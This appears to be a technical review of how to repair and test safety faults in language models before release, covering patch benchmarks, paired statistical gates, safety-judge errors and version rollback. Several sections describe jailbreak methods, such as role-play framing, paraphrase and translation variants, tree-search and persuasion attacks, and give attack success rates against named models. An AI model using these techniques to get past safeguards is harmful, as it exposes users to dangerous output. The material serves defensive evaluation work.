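Latif and colleagues repaired VibeThinker-3B by adding random noise to copies of its weights. Half of their 30 training prompts were harmful and half harmless. They ran 300 rounds and kept the checkpoint from round 150, when the score on separate validation prompts peaked. Each round also moved the weights 0.5% of the way back towards their starting values. During training, they gave the model an instruction to refuse harmful requests. They removed it for the final test because they could not count on downloaders to include it.

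The final test had 200 harmful prompts with eight responses to each.

| Version of VibeThinker-3B | Unsafe responses | Correct on 200 maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Repaired | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| Same repair without the pull towards the starting weights | 13.8% | 91.5% |

The reduction of 5.5 points has a 95% interval of 3.5 to 7.6, so sampling noise in the prompts is unlikely to explain it. The repaired model solved one fewer maths problem than the original. Without the pull towards the starting weights, the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Latif and colleagues had reason to collect eight responses per prompt. Two earlier runs with one response per prompt had the same recorded settings, but a rival training method looked 3.0 points worse than the original model in one and 5.5 points better in the other.

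The evidence is limited because Latif and colleagues trained the repair only once and had already used the 200 test prompts to check earlier experiments. They also had no proper test of over-refusal, since 15 of their 32 harmless requests were in the training set. The model could have become safer partly by refusing more requests of every kind, which a maths test would not reveal.

They also did not record the commit identifier of the VibeThinker-3B version they started from. Their software loaded the default version from a local cache. On a hub, the default version is an alias whose contents can change whenever the owner uploads new files, so somebody who repeats the experiment later might unknowingly start from different weights. A different result could then mean either that the repair is unreliable or that the model has changed.

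The omission affects this method twice, because the method starts from these weights and also pulls the model towards them in each round. Outsiders can't examine the repaired model either, because Latif and colleagues did not release its weights. The figures of 15.4% and 9.9% may well be right, but outsiders can't match either of them to exact files. Whoever still has the cache could fix half of the problem by publishing one line of text that identifies the starting weights.

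### Testing close to the repaired failure

A repair can pass a general test and still fail on requests close to the fault it was meant to correct. It may block the reported prompt but miss a paraphrase, or refuse harmless requests that look similar. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for both problems.

The researchers needed real failures, because a model that already refuses a prompt needs no repair for it. They gathered 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, removed duplicates and weak examples, and sent the remaining 15,314 to eight open-weight models. An automatic classifier identified 6,380 harmful responses. A language model then compared these in pairs, and the researchers used the results to rank each model's responses, much as chess ratings are calculated from games. They read the top 200 for each model and kept the 50 clearest, for a total of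 400 failures.

For each failure, a language model writes 29 related prompts:

- 19 harmful variants, made by paraphrasing, translating, misspelling, or changing the punctuation or capital letters
- 5 harmless prompts with the same structure as the original
- 5 harmless prompts that reuse its alarming words

Canesse and colleagues then calculate two scores. One is the share of the 20 harmful prompts, including the original, that the repaired model refuses. The other is the share of the 10 harmless prompts that it doesn't refuse.

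Wren-8B originally failed on the request for wifi-hacking instructions as dialogue in a play. A harmful variant might ask for a film script or put the request in Spanish. A harmless prompt with the same structure might ask for a scene in which one character teaches another to bake bread. Another harmless prompt might use the same words but ask how to tell whether somebody has broken into your wifi. Suppose the second candidate refuses 19 of the 20 harmful prompts but answers only 6 of the 10 harmless ones. The novelist would notice the problem on the first day, but the candidate would still pass the company's gate, where it refused 7.2% of 250 general requests, because few of those requests involve plays.

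Canesse and colleagues tested four methods that adjust a model's internal values while it runs. Methods that blocked harmful variants well could still make the model refuse many similar harmless requests, even when scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed. A developer who checked only the attacks and MMLU would have missed these refusals.

These methods don't change the weights, so the result may not apply to a repaired checkpoint. But Han and Takahashi's patch strengthens the same sort of direction, and their figures show a similar tradeoff between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests. Their held-out prompts also came from the same benchmarks as the prompts that produced the direction. Adding a test built around individual failures would help.

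On harmless prompts, PatchBench counts any response that isn't a refusal as a success, even nonsense, so somebody should read a sample of the responses. The developer should also run the incumbent on the same 30 prompts, since it may already refuse some of the harmless ones.

### What a repair should bring to the gate

Anyone who proposes publishing a repaired checkpoint should provide the results below. How large a difference must be to count is a separate, statistical question.

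- The commit identifiers of the starting checkpoint and the candidate, with the code and settings that turned one into the other.
- Attack success for the incumbent and the candidate on the same prompts, with several responses to each and without any safety instruction that downloaders might leave out.
- The original failure and its harmful variants, with the number that the candidate still answers.
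- Harmless prompts that resemble the failure in structure or wording, with the number that the candidate refuses.
- Over-refusal on a wider set of harmless prompts that played no part in the repair.
- Capability on several kinds of work, using tests on which the incumbent scores well enough for a loss to show.
- Every regression as an individual case, because an average can improve while particular users lose something they relied on.
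- The results of attacks that adapt to the candidate, or a plain statement that nobody has tried them.
- A sample of responses labelled by people, to show how often the automatic judge is wrong.
- The attacks that still work, and the reason for not training them away.

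## SURE and slice-wise tests: deciding whether an update may be released

A developer who has tested both the incumbent and the candidate still has to decide whether the results justify a release. *SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee, 2026) is a procedure for making that decision. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) describes a stricter test for updates that improve the average but make one group of cases worse. Han and colleagues intended their method for public services, and Zhang and colleagues did not test theirs on language models, so using either on a repaired checkpoint extends it to a new setting.

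### Counting the cases that changed

Suppose the company that makes Wren-8B has a new repair and tests it on 500 harmful prompts, 50 on each of ten topics. The current version gives a harmful response to 60 prompts (12%) and the newly repaired version to 40 (8%). Because both versions answered the same prompts, the company can also compare their responses to each one.

| | Candidate responds safely | Candidate fails |
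|---|---|---|
| Incumbent responds safely | 425 | 15 |
| Incumbent fails | 35 | 25 |

The repair fixed 35 failures and introduced 15 new ones. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026), which describes a release procedure for AI agents, calls the new failures pass-to-fail cases and the repaired ones fail-to-pass cases. It divides the first count by the number of cases that passed before the update, and the second by the number that failed. Here the pass-to-fail rate is 15 out of 440, or 3.4%, and the fail-to-pass rate is 35 out of 60, or 58%. AgentDevel changes an agent's instructions and code, not the model's weights, but the counts work the same way for a repaired checkpoint. A reviewer looks first at the pass-to-fail cases, then checks that the fixes fall mostly on the fault the update was meant to correct.

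Luck could explain some of the improvement. If the two versions were equally likely to fail, each of the 50 changed prompts would be like a coin toss, with a new failure as likely as a fix. The chance of 15 or fewer new failures would then be

p = [C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,15)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.003

where C(50,k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 50. This is the one-sided exact sign test. The two-sided version, usually called the exact McNemar test, doubles the figure to about 0.007. The 450 prompts with the same result on both versions drop out, since they don't favour either one.

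The test is good evidence that the candidate fails less often on prompts like these, but much weaker evidence about any single prompt. Suppose each version gives a harmful response to a prompt 10% of the time. With one response from each, the chance that the incumbent passes and the candidate fails is 9% (0.9 × 0.1), and the reverse is equally likely. Over 500 such prompts, a company would expect about 45 apparent regressions and 45 apparent fixes from two versions that behave identically.

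Repeated sampling can separate real changes from noise. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three hosted OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) 900 questions, 50 times each. The questions tested graduate-level knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Xu and Wu counted a question as changed only if the difference was statistically clear and the success rate had moved by at least 20 percentage points. All nine comparisons showed both reliable gains and reliable losses. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, for example, the average score on hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points, but while success rates rose reliably on 17% of the problems, they fell reliably on 6%. The method found almost no changes when Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels at random, so noise is unlikely to explain the results.

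These are capability tests, and safety failures may not follow the same pattern, but the method would still suit a promotion gate. A developer may not need 50 runs. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a similar study of smaller open-weight models, found that a single run missed 42% of the reliably changed questions, and it recommends at least three samples per question. A developer should run both versions the same number of times, because rerunning only the candidate's failures and keeping the better result would make any candidate look safer.

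### The SURE procedure

Han and colleagues address the problem that an update can improve the total safety score while bringing back failures that an earlier version had stopped. Under SURE, the developer first freezes the safety suite, so that both versions answer the same prompts and nobody can drop an inconvenient prompt after seeing the results. The developer also declares a judge policy, the rule for turning responses into safety labels. An exact paired test then compares the two versions' labels. The test is called exact because it calculates the probability by counting the possible outcomes, as in the coin calculation above, which matters when only a few cases have changed.

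The result is one of three outcomes:

- RELEASE allows the update to go out.
- BLOCK stops it.
- ESCALATE sends it for further review.

SURE also produces an audit card, a short record of the evidence behind the decision. For Wren-8B, the card would contain:

- the paired counts: 425 prompts safe on both versions, 25 harmful on both, 35 fixed and 15 new failures
- the judge policy and its assumptions, such as whether a refusal followed by harmful details counts as safe
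- the gate's sensitivity: whether another reasonable paired test would have changed the decision
- a comparison with human labels on a sample of responses

Han and colleagues tried the procedure on 10 pairs of models with 12 different judges, which gave 120 decisions. The gate blocked the update in 56 of them when it used the exact test. Other paired tests agreed with the exact test in 95 of 96 comparisons, but changing the judge had a large effect. For some pairs none of the 12 judges led to a block, and for at least one pair 11 of them did.

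Five people then labelled 300 cases without seeing the judges' verdicts. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The comparison showed that some judges gave stable results but little information. In an extreme case, a judge that labelled every response safe would find no changed cases, so every statistical test would give the same result and the gate would never block an update.

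A developer could therefore choose a statistical test carefully and still make the wrong decision because of the judge. The experiments don't establish how often SURE's decisions were right, because when judges disagree, it isn't always clear which one is wrong.

ESCALATE would be a sensible outcome when judges disagree or when the chosen judge performs poorly against human labels. Escalating only when the judge reports low confidence would be risky. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studied judges that pass on uncertain cases to another evaluator, found that these judges also make confident errors and concluded that no automated judge should decide consequential cases alone.

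### Errors in the judge

A judge's mistakes would do little harm to a comparison if they affected both versions equally. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) checked a judge, WildGuard, against two people who labelled a sample of responses from 12 models without knowing the model or the judge's verdict. WildGuard was right 88% of the time, but it did worse on jailbreak prompts. On two collections of them, only 58% and 60% of the responses it flagged as harmful were harmful according to the human labels. If the same were true of Wren-8B, about 16 of the candidate's 40 failures would be false alarms.

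A repair can also change how the model writes, and then the judge's errors may no longer cancel out when the two versions are compared. *Know Thy Judge* reports that small changes, such as a change in the style of a response, can shift a safety judge's error rate by up to 0.24. Suppose both versions of Wren-8B give 50 harmful responses in 500. The judge misses 10% of the incumbent's harmful responses, but 34% of the candidate's because they open with a polite warning. The company would count 45 failures for the incumbent and 33 for the candidate, and wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

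The wording of the judge's instructions is another source of error. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that when one model judged DeepSeek V3 using 12 sets of instructions, the measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from rewording the instructions without changing their structure. Most repairs produce a smaller difference than this, so a company that rewrites its judge's instructions between two tests can't compare the results.

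A developer also can't assume that the judge will apply a written definition of harm. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition that differed from the one they already tended to use. If Wren-8B's makers allow crime scenes in fiction but forbid working instructions, they need to check on real examples that the judge makes the same distinction.

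Hosted judges also change over time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared old and new versions of judges that scored essays. Updates made some judges harsher and others more lenient, even within one model family. During the study, a provider restricted access to one of the older versions. Essay marking is very different from safety testing, but the remedy is the same. Developers should record the judge's exact version, save every response, and score both models again whenever the judge changes. This is easier with a judge whose weights can be downloaded, because the developer can keep a copy.

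Setting the judge's temperature to 0 is often meant to make its verdicts repeatable. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined an open-source testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute and found that it didn't set the temperature, so the provider used its default of 1.0. Borderline responses could therefore pass on one run and fail on the next. Tamba considers fixing the temperature necessary but says it won't guarantee the same verdict every time.

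One way to measure this noise is to run the unchanged incumbent twice. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of how safety suffers when an operator runs fewer parts of a large model to save computing, reruns the incumbent with the prompts in a different order and counts how many labels change. When it tests an update, it treats only the label changes beyond that number as an effect of the update.

### Testing each slice

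A slice is a group of test cases that the developer defines in advance, such as one topic or one language. Suppose one of Wren-8B's ten slices covers stalking. The incumbent fails on 4 of its 50 prompts and the candidate fails on 12, because it fixes 1 failure and introduces 9 new ones. The candidate has 20 fewer failures overall, but someone who uses the model on a website for victims of stalking would be better off with the incumbent.

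Zhang and colleagues compare the candidate's expected score with the incumbent's in every slice. If q_s is the expected score in slice s, where higher is better, the difference is

D_s = q_s(candidate) − q_s(incumbent)

For each slice s, the developer chooses a tolerance, ε_s, the largest acceptable loss in that slice. The starting hypothesis is that the candidate loses at least this much, D_s ≤ −ε_s. The developer releases the candidate only if they can reject that hypothesis in every slice, and otherwise keeps the incumbent. The error budget, α, is the largest acceptable chance of releasing a candidate that loses more than the tolerance in any slice.

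This is a test of non-inferiority, so the candidate is released only if the data show that it is worse by no more than the tolerance. A weaker rule would release the candidate unless the test detected harm. The two rules differ most when the data are poor. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the candidate is 20 points worse, the tolerance is 5 points and the estimate has a standard error of 10 points. The weaker rule would release this candidate about 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority test less than 0.1% of the time. Releasing it whenever the estimate fell within the tolerance, without any test, would do so about 7% of the time. Harm is harder to detect in a small test, so under the weaker rule a developer could make release more likely by testing less.

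The weaker rule gets worse with more slices, because analysts often divide the 5% error rate by the number of slices to avoid false alarms, which makes each warning harder to trigger. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate that slightly exceeded the tolerance in one slice and was better in all the others, with 512 examples per slice.

| Rule | Harmful releases with 1 slice | With 8 slices | With 32 slices |
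|---|---|---|---|
| Release if the estimates are within tolerance | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Release unless harm is detected | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Release only if every slice passes a non-inferiority test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The 99.7% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the loss in the bad slice was 2.2 points, only 0.2 above the tolerance. Still, only the non-inferiority test kept to its stated error rate in the simulation, staying below 5%.

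That test doesn't need the error budget divided among the slices. A harmful candidate exceeds the tolerance in at least one slice, and it can be released only if it passes the test in that slice. The chance that it passes that test is at most 5%, however many slices there are. But a good candidate also has to pass every test, so the more slices there are, the more likely it is to fail one by chance.

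### Which rules would release Wren-8B?

The table shows several rules applied to the same candidate, assuming that none of the other nine slices got worse. The error rate is 5% and the tolerance is 3 percentage points.

| Rule | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer failures in total | 40 against 60 | Release |
| Sign test shows an improvement in total | p ≈ 0.003 | Release |
| Non-inferiority in total | Change in failure rate is at most −1.7 points, by a standard approximation | Release |
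| No slice shows harm, at 5% per slice | Stalking: p ≈ 0.011 | Block |
| No slice shows harm, with the 5% divided among ten slices | 0.011 is above 0.005 | Release |
| Non-inferiority in every slice | Stalking: failures rose by 16 points | Block |
| No more than 5% failures in total | 8% | Block |
| No new failures at all | 15 | Block |

The p-value of 0.011 is the chance of at least 9 new failures among the 10 stalking prompts whose outcome changed, if the two versions were equally safe. Dividing the test's allowed error rate by ten changes the decision from block to release, even though failures in that slice have tripled.

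The rule against any new failures would block almost every candidate, because sampling noise alone would produce some. It would make more sense for a short list of prompts where a single failure is serious, with several responses sampled for each prompt.

Under the limit of 5% in total, the company would reject a candidate with 8% failures and keep an incumbent with 12%. Zhang and colleagues' fallback has the same limitation, because their guarantee compares every candidate with the incumbent, and the incumbent can't be worse than itself. If the company made the repair because the incumbent is dangerous, keeping the incumbent also needs a justification. This case would suit ESCALATE. A reviewer might ask for a second repair aimed at stalking, or decide that the old fault is serious enough to accept the new one. The review should happen before the upload, since a later rollback on the hub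 won't change copies that people have already downloaded.

### Why the small studies certified no upgrade

Zhang and colleagues tested their procedure on small neural networks that recognise handwritten digits, treating each of the ten digits as a slice. After training a network, they trained it further on only the digits 0 to 4 so that it would forget the others. Average accuracy over five runs fell from 94.8% to 73.0%. They also searched for mixtures of the old and new weights that kept the old accuracy. Some had about the same average accuracy as the incumbent, but every mixture they proposed failed the gate, so all five runs ended with the incumbent.

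The researchers then tried a gentler update, continuing the training on all ten digits. This raised average accuracy to 95.9%, and the proposed mixtures scored 95.7% and 95.4%. Again, none of the mixtures passed.

The tests had only 35 to 37 images per digit and a tolerance of 3 points. The release rule used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of error that holds for any scores within a known range. For n independent examples scored from 0 to 1, the margin at the 5% level is

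√(2 × ln(20) / n)

With 36 images, this is about 0.41, or 41 points. A candidate would have to score about 38 points higher than the incumbent to prove that it wasn't 3 points worse. Since the incumbent was already about 95% accurate, no network could have passed. If the two versions had equal observed scores, the test would need about 6,700 images per digit. The failures therefore reflect the small size of the test and are weak evidence about the quality of the updates.

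Wren-8B's 500 prompts would be too few for this rule as well. The margin for the total is 11 points, so the candidate would fail to prove non-inferiority even before the company looked at the slices. Tests that compare the two versions prompt by prompt need far less data. If results change on about 10% of prompts between versions, as they do here, a standard approximation suggests that about 700 prompts would give an equally good candidate an 80% chance of passing in one slice at a tolerance of 3 points. With ten slices, the company would need about 1,500 prompts in each for the same chance of passing them all. This is still expensive, but feasible for a company that can generate prompts automatically and judge them reliably.

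A perfect score leaves uncertainty too. Suppose a candidate has no failures in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

So the one-sided 95% upper bound is close to 1%, which would mean 10,000 harmful responses per million such requests. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this bound. The bound is high for very small tests. *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer* (2026), a study of automatic debugging for AI agents, reports 0 errors in 20 cases, with an upper bound of 13.9%.

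The calculation needs independent trials. Ten responses to each of 30 prompts also make 300, but the company would learn much less from them about how the model handles new prompts. Slight rewordings of one prompt cause the same problem.

### Setting thresholds and testing more than once

If the company chooses its slices after seeing the results, it can hide the stalking problem by merging that topic with a larger one that improved. It should therefore write down the slices, the tolerances, the statistical test and the judge before it runs the final test. *SafeStart*, for example, treats its repair as non-inferior if the upper end of a 90% interval for the rise in harmful responses is below 3 points, and names the models, judge and type of attack to which this applies.

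The choice of test matters when results are close. Latif and colleagues compared reasoning settings of Qwen3. For one model size, a resampling method gave an interval just above zero, which is significant at the 5% level, but the exact test gave p = 0.0535, which is not. Both methods are legitimate, and they reported both. A company that could choose the test after seeing the results would be tempted to use whichever one favoured a release.

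No general rule gives the right tolerance, and AgentDevel deliberately sets none. A tolerance of 3 percentage points may be reasonable for mild insults, but on a topic such as making explosives it would allow up to 30 more harmful responses per 1,000 requests. The company should set a smaller tolerance where a failure would do more damage, and then work out how many prompts the test needs. If it chose the number of prompts first, the amount of harm it accepts would depend on the size of the test.

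Several attempts also make a false pass more likely. Suppose a company makes ten equally good repairs, each just short of acceptable, and tests them independently at the 5% level. The chance that at least one passes by luck is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The company would then publish the candidate that passed by chance, with a test record that looks sound. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation with 100 harmful candidates, releasing any candidate that passed led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% error limit by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

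A less demanding solution is to use two sets of prompts. The company can try as many repairs as it likes on the development set, then choose one candidate and test it once on prompts that played no part in the choice. Alternatively, it can order its candidates beforehand and test each at the 5% level, as long as it stops at the first failure.

Changing a model after it fails a test and retesting it on the same prompts is a new attempt that reuses old data. In the opening example, the second Wren-8B candidate passed after the first had failed. If the company used the first candidate's mistakes to design the second and then reused the same prompts, the pass was easier to get than it appears. AgentDevel's gate has this weakness because it uses the same cases to design and accept each change. AgentDevel keeps a separate test set, but uses it only for one final report after all the release decisions.

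Small losses can also add up over several releases. Five updates that each lose 3 points could leave the model 15 points worse than the original, even though each passed its gate. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older version, as well as with the incumbent, would prevent this. The chance of error also adds up, so a company that plans five releases and wants an overall error rate of 5% could allow 1% for each.

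### New attacks and the move from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5

The main objection to a frozen suite is that attackers aren't limited to its prompts. Developers get to know those prompts, train against them and eventually have a model that does well on the suite and badly elsewhere. A suite built from attacks that worked on the incumbent also favors the candidate, which may fail on other prompts that nobody has looked for. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* makes this concern more serious, since even models trained in the same way have different weaknesses.

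*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, recommends testing each update on two sets, a lasting regression set and a fresh set of requests that differ from earlier ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, suggests building the regression set from real incidents and adding new attacks as they appear. A company can do this under SURE if it freezes the suite for each comparison and adds to it between releases. It then has to run the incumbent on the new prompts too. Variants of the reported fault belong in the lasting set, along with similar harmless requests that the repaired model might wrongly refuse.

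A company can also keep the attacker's goals fixed and let the wording adapt to each model. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, did this with three hosted Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco used 7,826 harmful goals and two kinds of attack on all three models. One is a tree search that works like PAIR but follows several rewordings of the request at once and drops the weak ones. The other is a persuasion attack, in which the attacker model rewrites the request only once, for example by claiming authority or a professional purpose. Five models from different companies judged the apparent successes, and at least four had to agree.

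| Successful attacks | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks, all topics | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search, cybersecurity | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Tree search, child safety | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Persuasion, child safety | 2.9% | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| Persuasion, all topics | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |

Fable 5 was much harder to attack than Opus 4.8 overall, but it was the weakest of the three on misinformation, where 21.7% of attacks succeeded. Fable 5.1 then resisted tree search on child safety better than Fable 5 did, but was far worse at resisting persuasion. A gate based only on the overall result would have approved the change from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 without revealing the misinformation problem.

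The child-safety figures also show that slices by topic may be too coarse. Across both kinds of attack, 77 attacks on this topic succeeded against Fable 5 and 75 against Fable 5.1. A test of the whole slice would have found almost no change, although one kind of attack succeeded about half as often and the other went from 1 success to 34. To detect these changes, the company would have had to test each combination of topic and attack, with enough prompts for each.

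Some of the differences depend on how Franco counted. Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91.0% of the attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. Among the attempts that got a response, tree search succeeded in 10.1% against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, so most of Fable 5's apparent advantage over Opus 4.8 against this attack came from not answering. The differences in persuasion remained. The ranking also depended on the judge policy. When only one or two judges had to agree, Opus 4.8 was the weakest model overall instead of Fable 5.1.

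Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. A stronger attacker could explain part of the rise in persuasion, but not why tree search became less successful on child safety. He trusts the direction of the change more than its size. Running Fable 5 against the newer attacker would settle much of the doubt, but he had not done so.

Other models have also become less safe from one version to the next. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios and finds regressions in the Grok and GPT families that are too large to be explained by sampling noise. Changes in four other families were within the noise, as one would expect with only 40 scenarios.

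For Wren-8B, the company could keep a fixed list of harmful goals, run the same attacks against the incumbent and the candidate, and compare the results goal by goal. It would also have to keep the attacker's exact weights and settings, because otherwise a change in the attacker could look like a change in the model.

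## Version records and rollback: a release system compared with Hugging Face

A promotion gate that approves 5% of harmful candidates will eventually approve one. When that happens, the developer needs to know which files they published, which version came before, and how to restore that version.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) describes a release system that keeps version records. Most of the paper is about training a small language model to predict what short programs print, but its appendices cover Splinter, the program that decides whether a newly trained model may replace the current one. Hugging Face offers many of the same parts, but developers have to put them together themselves.

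### Four checks before a release

Splinter compares each candidate with the incumbent in four checks. The candidate must pass all of them on material not used in its training.

| Check | What the candidate has to do |
|---|---|
| Improvement | Beat the incumbent in a one-sided exact sign test at the 5% level, and solve at least as many tasks in total |
| Retention | Lose no more than 5 percentage points on the tests kept from each earlier release |
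| Anchor | Lose no more than 2 points on a fixed set of general tasks |
| Serving | Show the right digest on the ordinary server, and agree with the answers it gave in the training software on at least 75% of up to eight tasks |

Splinter marks a check with no result as failed and gives the reason as "not measured". A forgotten test therefore blocks the release, which is the safeguard Microsoft needed for WizardLM-2. The rule also covers less obvious accidents, such as a test program that crashes and leaves an empty results file.

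The rule had a gap, however. Splinter can also run warning tasks, called canaries, but skips them if nobody supplies any. In the version of the code that the paper mainly describes, one route to a release supplied none. A later version supplies up to 20. A developer who copies the rule should keep the list of required tests outside the gate, so that an empty list can't count as a pass.

Schröder added the requirement on total tasks after a misleading comparison. The older model had solved 21 of 46 coding tasks and the candidate only 15. But Splinter withholds attempts in which a model encountered hidden test material, which left 23 tasks to compare. The candidate won 5 of these and lost 3, so the worse model appeared slightly ahead. Withheld attempts now count as unsolved. A safety test can mislead in the same way if the developer drops every prompt on which the judge gave no verdict.

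Small tests also cause problems. The sign test counts related tasks as one family. If only four families have different results, a candidate that wins all four still gets p = 0.0625, so no candidate can pass. On a 40-question anchor test, a net loss of one answer is 2.5 points, which exceeds the tolerance of 2. Splinter now has a 200-question version.

The serving check guards against testing one file and releasing another. Eight tasks are enough to show that the server has loaded the wrong adapter, but too few to detect a subtle change. In a separate, much larger comparison, Schröder ran a 27-billion-weight model with its adapter both in the training software and on the server. At 68,407 points in recorded text, the two set-ups gave the same most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) 97.8% of the time.

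All four checks measure capability, not safety, so a model that had learned to give burglary instructions could pass them all. To use this gate for repairs, a developer would have to change what the checks measure. For Wren-8B, the improvement check could cover the role-play fault and its variants, and the anchor check could include harmless requests as well as mathematics. The retention check could cover every fault fixed in earlier versions, with a tolerance much smaller than 5 points for the serious ones.

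The retention tests for repairs would also need to include the faults that the company repaired. Schröder points out that when Splinter teaches a model facts, its retention tests contain facts that the earlier release never learned, so passing them is no evidence that the model still knows what it was taught.

### The manifest, the alias and the way back

When a candidate passes, Splinter writes a release manifest, a file that records what the release contains and where it came from. Splinter writes each manifest once and will not overwrite it. The table shows the main manifest entries for the repaired Wren-8B, which the company has published as version 1.1. The details are invented.

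| Manifest entry | Contents for Wren-8B 1.1 |
|---|---|
| Artifact | Digests of the weights, tokenizer, configuration and chat template |
| Parent | Wren-8B 1.0, the version with the role-play fault |
| Datasets | Role-play requests with refusals, and harmless requests that resemble them |
| Replay | Examples from earlier repairs that the company mixed into the training |
| Training settings | Learning rate, number of steps, random seed |
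| Gate report | Every score and threshold, as well as the final decision |
| Terms | Licences of the model and the training data |

A separate command traces any file back to its original sources and forward to everything made from it. If the makers of Wren-8B found mislabelled examples in a dataset, they could list every release that had used it. The command covers only files in the developer's store, so it would not find a derivative that someone else had published on a hub.

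The alias, called "policy:default" in Splinter, is a name that points to the current release. The server uses whichever release the alias points to, so users get a new version as soon as the alias moves. To prevent accidents, Splinter moves the alias only if it still points to the release that the candidate was compared with.

Suppose two engineers repair Wren-8B 1.1 at the same time. Anna fixes a fault with Spanish prompts, Ben fixes one with long conversations, and both candidates beat 1.1 in the gate. Anna publishes first. If Ben's upload then replaced the current version, it would remove Anna's fix, and nobody would have compared the two candidates. Splinter prevents this by treating Ben's upload as a request to move the alias from 1.1 to his candidate. The request fails because the alias no longer points to 1.1. Ben has to start again from Anna's version, because Splinter accepts only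 candidates trained from the incumbent.

The rollback command moves the alias to the release from which the current one was trained, and fails if there is none. This is safer than moving it down one version number. If the company withdraws a faulty version 1.1, returns to 1.0 and trains 1.2 from it, rolling back from 1.2 restores 1.0 rather than 1.1.

A repaired model's parent, though, is the version with the fault that the repair was meant to correct. As Schröder describes it, the command doesn't test the version it restores. In *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, a theoretical paper on how machine learning changes software development, Alenezi (2026) explains that an approved system may stop meeting its requirements as conditions change, even if nobody modifies it. Wren-8B 1.0 passed its tests before anyone knew about the role-play trick. Before it needs to roll back,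 the company should therefore run its current tests on the fallback version and decide which faults would make a rollback worse than leaving the new version up.

The evidence that Splinter works as described is limited. Schröder's automated checks confirm that the code contains the definitions, tests and messages that the paper lists, but not that it behaves as described. The main experiments used a simpler gate, which accepted any candidate with more gains than losses on a development set. In the final series it accepted all twelve candidates, although three of the gains were not statistically significant. None of the reported experiments tests the rollback command.

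### Gates and rollback in simulated robots

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how well a gate and a rollback rule catch bad updates. They tested both on a simulated robot that has to use two arms to put a peg into a hole. The neural networks that control the robot continue to train, and each round of training produces a new version.

The researchers did four runs of 13 rounds with each release policy. In rounds 5, 8 and 11 they damaged the new version by adding random noise to all its weights, which gave 12 damaged versions per policy. They compared three policies:

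- With no gate, every new version goes into use.
- With the gate, the new and current versions each make 30 fresh attempts at the task, and the new one goes into use only if its average reward is within 10% of the current one's. The reward is a score for progress on the task.
- With rollback, every new version goes into use, but the previous one returns if the reward falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

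| Policy | Damaged versions caught | Average drop in reward when the damage occurred | Undamaged versions rejected or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 of 12 | 14.5% | None |
| Gate | 12 of 12 | None | 22.5% |
| Rollback | 9 of 12 | 17.6% | None |

The gate's perfect score was almost certain from the start, because the damage in its tests reduced the reward by 16.0% to 36.4% and the gate allowed a drop of only 10%. Its rejection rate for undamaged versions is more informative. That rate was zero in two of the runs, but 40% and 50% in the other two. Some of these rejections may have been correct, since ordinary training can also make a model worse, and Qin and colleagues had no independent way to tell.

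Rollback caught all three damaged versions in each of three runs, but none in the fourth. In that run, the reward fell by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, all below the rule's 15% threshold, which was too high to catch the damage. The third drop was 13.4% when measured against the median of the last three rounds but 19.2% against their mean, so a rule based on the mean would have restored the old version.

A follow-up test with different amounts of noise showed that the threshold misses milder damage. At up to 40% of the original noise level, no damaged version triggered a rollback. At the full level, the final models from two of the runs lost 17.7% and 18.3% on average, close enough to the threshold for chance to determine whether a rollback was triggered. Since all three misses came from one run, Qin and colleagues treat the result as four observations instead of twelve independent ones.

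Timing is another reason to prefer a gate, because a rollback rule can act only after the bad version is in use. By then the robot has already performed worse, and on a hub, people would already have downloaded the files.

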